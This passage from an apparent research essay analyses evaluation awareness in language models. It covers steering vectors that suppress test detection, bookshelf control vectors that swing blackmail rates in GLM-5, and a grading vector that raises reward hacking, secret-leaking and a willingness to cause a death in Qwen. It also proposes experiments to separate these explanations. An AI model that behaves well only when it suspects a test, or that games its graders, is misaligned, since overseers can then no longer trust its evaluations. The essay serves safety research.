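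Three of the four vectors meant to represent awareness had little effect, which would be odd if awareness were responsible. The fourth may contain something else. Subtracting it pushes the model towards "having a conversation with a user", and the largest increases were in compliance with harmful users and harmful instructions. The subtraction might therefore have made the model more accommodating, whether or not it treated the scenario as real.

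The same experiment shows that a lack of misbehaviour can also mislead. Blackmail stayed near zero under every vector. But the researchers still found frequent signs of unspoken test awareness in the blackmail scenario after steering, using an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The low rate therefore does not show how the model would behave if it were unaware of the test. Anthropic adds that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, the model would also do this in real use, and tests that suppress it would overstate the danger.

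This audit did not settle the question. In its review of the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### A bookshelf that changes blackmail

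Researchers at UK AISI repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a Chinese model whose weights are public. They tested the model with a scenario in which company emails tempt it to commit blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article, describes the results but gives no rates or numbers of trials, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

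One control vector came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. According to Smith, it changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from the prompts of Hua and colleagues. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent statements that the situation was a test.

The result casts doubt on the control more than on the idea that awareness affects behaviour. If the shelf vector also changed awareness, that change could still explain the fall in blackmail. The UK AISI researchers believe that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect, but they want more evidence before anyone relies on them for safety claims. They also had some early success with vectors that change how the model interprets a test's purpose, instead of whether it detects a test.

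The effects did not always grow with steering strength. One vector could also reduce mentions of tests while making blackmail rarer among the replies that did not mention one. This could happen without any change in the model's actions, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that awareness prevents blackmail. Suppose 60 of 100 unsteered replies mention a test and contain no blackmail, while 20 of the other 40 contain blackmail. If steering only removes the mention from 40 of the first 60, then 80 replies do not mention a test, and 20 of them contain blackmail. The blackmail rate among replies that do not mention a test falls from 50% to 25%, although the total number of replies containing blackmail is the same. Reporting the blackmail rate across all replies avoids this problem.

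### Steering towards an automated grader

A related 2026 experiment shows that even a random vector can have opposite effects when its sign is reversed. Researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B by adding a vector at one layer, built from 270 pairs of prompts to contrast automated grading with grading by a person. Steering towards automated grading made the model more willing to cause a man's death in one scenario and to leak company secrets in another. The model also gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. But the same vector had almost no harmful effect in the blackmail scenario.

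The researchers had not included control vectors, so a reader recreated the grading vector and compared it with a random vector of the same length. The table shows the reader's results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3. It also shows half the difference between them, which is the part of the effect that reverses when the sign of the strength is reversed. The reward-hacking gap measures how far the model satisfies a flawed grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

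| Measure | Grading vector, −0.3 / +0.3 | Random vector, −0.3 / +0.3 | Half the difference, grading | Half the difference, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a death | 14% / 84% | 54% / 36% | 35 points | 9 points |
| Leaking secrets | 34% / 92% | 94% / 48% | 29 points | 23 points |
| Reward-hacking gap | 5 / 32 | 17 / 14 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 88.1% / 79.6% | 85.3% / 85.7% | 4.25 points | 0.2 points |

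The random vector barely affected reward hacking, truthfulness or the model's scores on personality questions, which makes the grading vector's effects on those measures look specific. But in the leaking scenario, reversing the random vector changed the rate by 46 points. All the rates in the two scenarios are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 runs each. If each did have 50 runs, such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At a strength of 0.1, the random vector also produced more leaking with the negative sign (78%) than with the positive one (62%).

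The grading vector is also confounded, because its prompts differ both in who grades the answer and in whether the grader rewards correctness or overall quality. The reader separated these components and found that the correctness component alone changed the death rate from 22% to 92%, while the component for whether the grader is human or automated changed it from 32% to 74%. For reward hacking, the type of grader mattered more. A single name such as "automated grading" therefore covers two influences, and which one matters more depends on the test.

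### Why a generic fallback cannot explain opposite effects

For a small push, the change in the log-odds of blackmail is approximately

α g·v + ½ α² vᵀHv

Here g points in the direction in activation space that raises the log-odds fastest, its length is the steepness of that rise, and H describes how g changes as the activation moves. Reversing v flips the sign of the first term but leaves the second unchanged. A fallback that depends only on how strongly steering disturbs the model belongs in the second term, because v and −v are equally long, so it should move the blackmail rate the same way for both signs. The shelf vector caused blackmail with one sign and prevented it with the other, so most of its effect must depend on direction.

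Larger pushes do not follow this formula exactly, and two opposite pushes of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. One might damage a trained refusal while the other hardly affects it. In that case, the less damaging push should leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged, but steering towards the top shelf reportedly made the model mention tests more often.

The pretraining prior could still contribute to the result. Blackmail may be the most likely continuation of the story, and pointing out the test may be a habit from post-training. A vector that slightly weakens this habit would then make blackmail more likely, while the opposite vector would strengthen the habit. The vector's direction would determine whether the model misbehaves, but the form of the misbehaviour would come from the prior.

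A small influence can change a model's behavior a lot if the model is close to undecided. If the unsteered blackmail rate is 50%, a change of 3 in log-odds raises it to 95% or lowers it to 5%. Many vectors will therefore look powerful in a scenario where the model is nearly undecided, and some unrelated vectors will raise the blackmail rate while others lower it.

This can happen even if the shelf sentences have no hidden meaning, because g·v is almost never exactly zero, and its magnitude tends to be larger for vectors built from text than for random ones. Steering at every layer also adds a term for each layer, and these terms can accumulate. The random vector in the leaking scenario had a large effect at only one layer, so an accidental influence on a single decision seems quite possible.

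Hidden meaning is also a plausible explanation. English associates "top" with success and "bottom" with failure, and a vector built from the two words could carry some of that association. Testing many sentence pairs would help separate the explanations. If pairs that use "upper" and "lower", or cups instead of books, shift the blackmail rate in the same direction, the meaning probably matters. If the direction varies between pairs, an accidental influence is more likely, though averaging over the pairs would hide that variation.

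### Results that would distinguish the explanations

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Return to pretrained behaviour | Both signs, and random vectors that disturb the model equally, increase blackmail and make replies resemble those of the base model |
| Hidden meaning in the control | Reworded versions of the shelf contrast have the same effect, including in other scenarios |
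| A sensitive scenario | Unrelated vectors have large effects of varying sign in this scenario but small effects in others |
| A real effect of awareness | Several differently built awareness vectors increase blackmail when suppressed, by more than the controls, and do so mainly in scenarios that look like tests |

An easy way to test the last explanation is to count how many awareness vectors raise the blackmail rate and how many lower it. If the vectors affected blackmail only by accident, each would be about equally likely to do either, and ten vectors would all raise it about once in a thousand experiments (1/2¹⁰). The vectors need to point in clearly different directions, because near-copies would have nearly the same effect. The model also has to misbehave sometimes without steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on the honeypots, so a vector that improved its behaviour there would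 have appeared to do nothing.

The same limit affects the random features in that experiment, but they still provide some evidence. If each had strongly pushed behaviour in a random direction, about half of the ten should have caused misbehaviour, and none did. The shelf result from GLM-5 therefore does not automatically apply to Sonnet 4.5. On the deception and sycophancy tests for Opus 4.5, scores could rise or fall, and suppressing awareness sometimes improved behaviour, so these tests give weaker support for a consistent effect.

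Changing the prompt can test the role of awareness without steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, and that removing instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminates awareness even in capable models. An auditor could remove these instructions in the blackmail scenario and compare the result with steering. If both methods reduced awareness by a similar amount and increased blackmail, the increase would be hard to attribute to the disturbance from steering. Removing the instructions might also make the model reflect less on ethics, so the auditor should make the same change in a version of the scenario that shows no sign of being a test.

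Experimenters could check the shelf vector more directly using the model with the type-hint habit. They could add or subtract the vector during a test and count the type hints. If the vector switched type hints on and off as the awareness vector does, it would probably be changing awareness. If it changed blackmail but not type hints, its effect on blackmail would more likely come from the scenario or from the model's caution. They would need to run the blackmail test on the same model, because a vector built for GLM-5 has no defined meaning in another model's activations.
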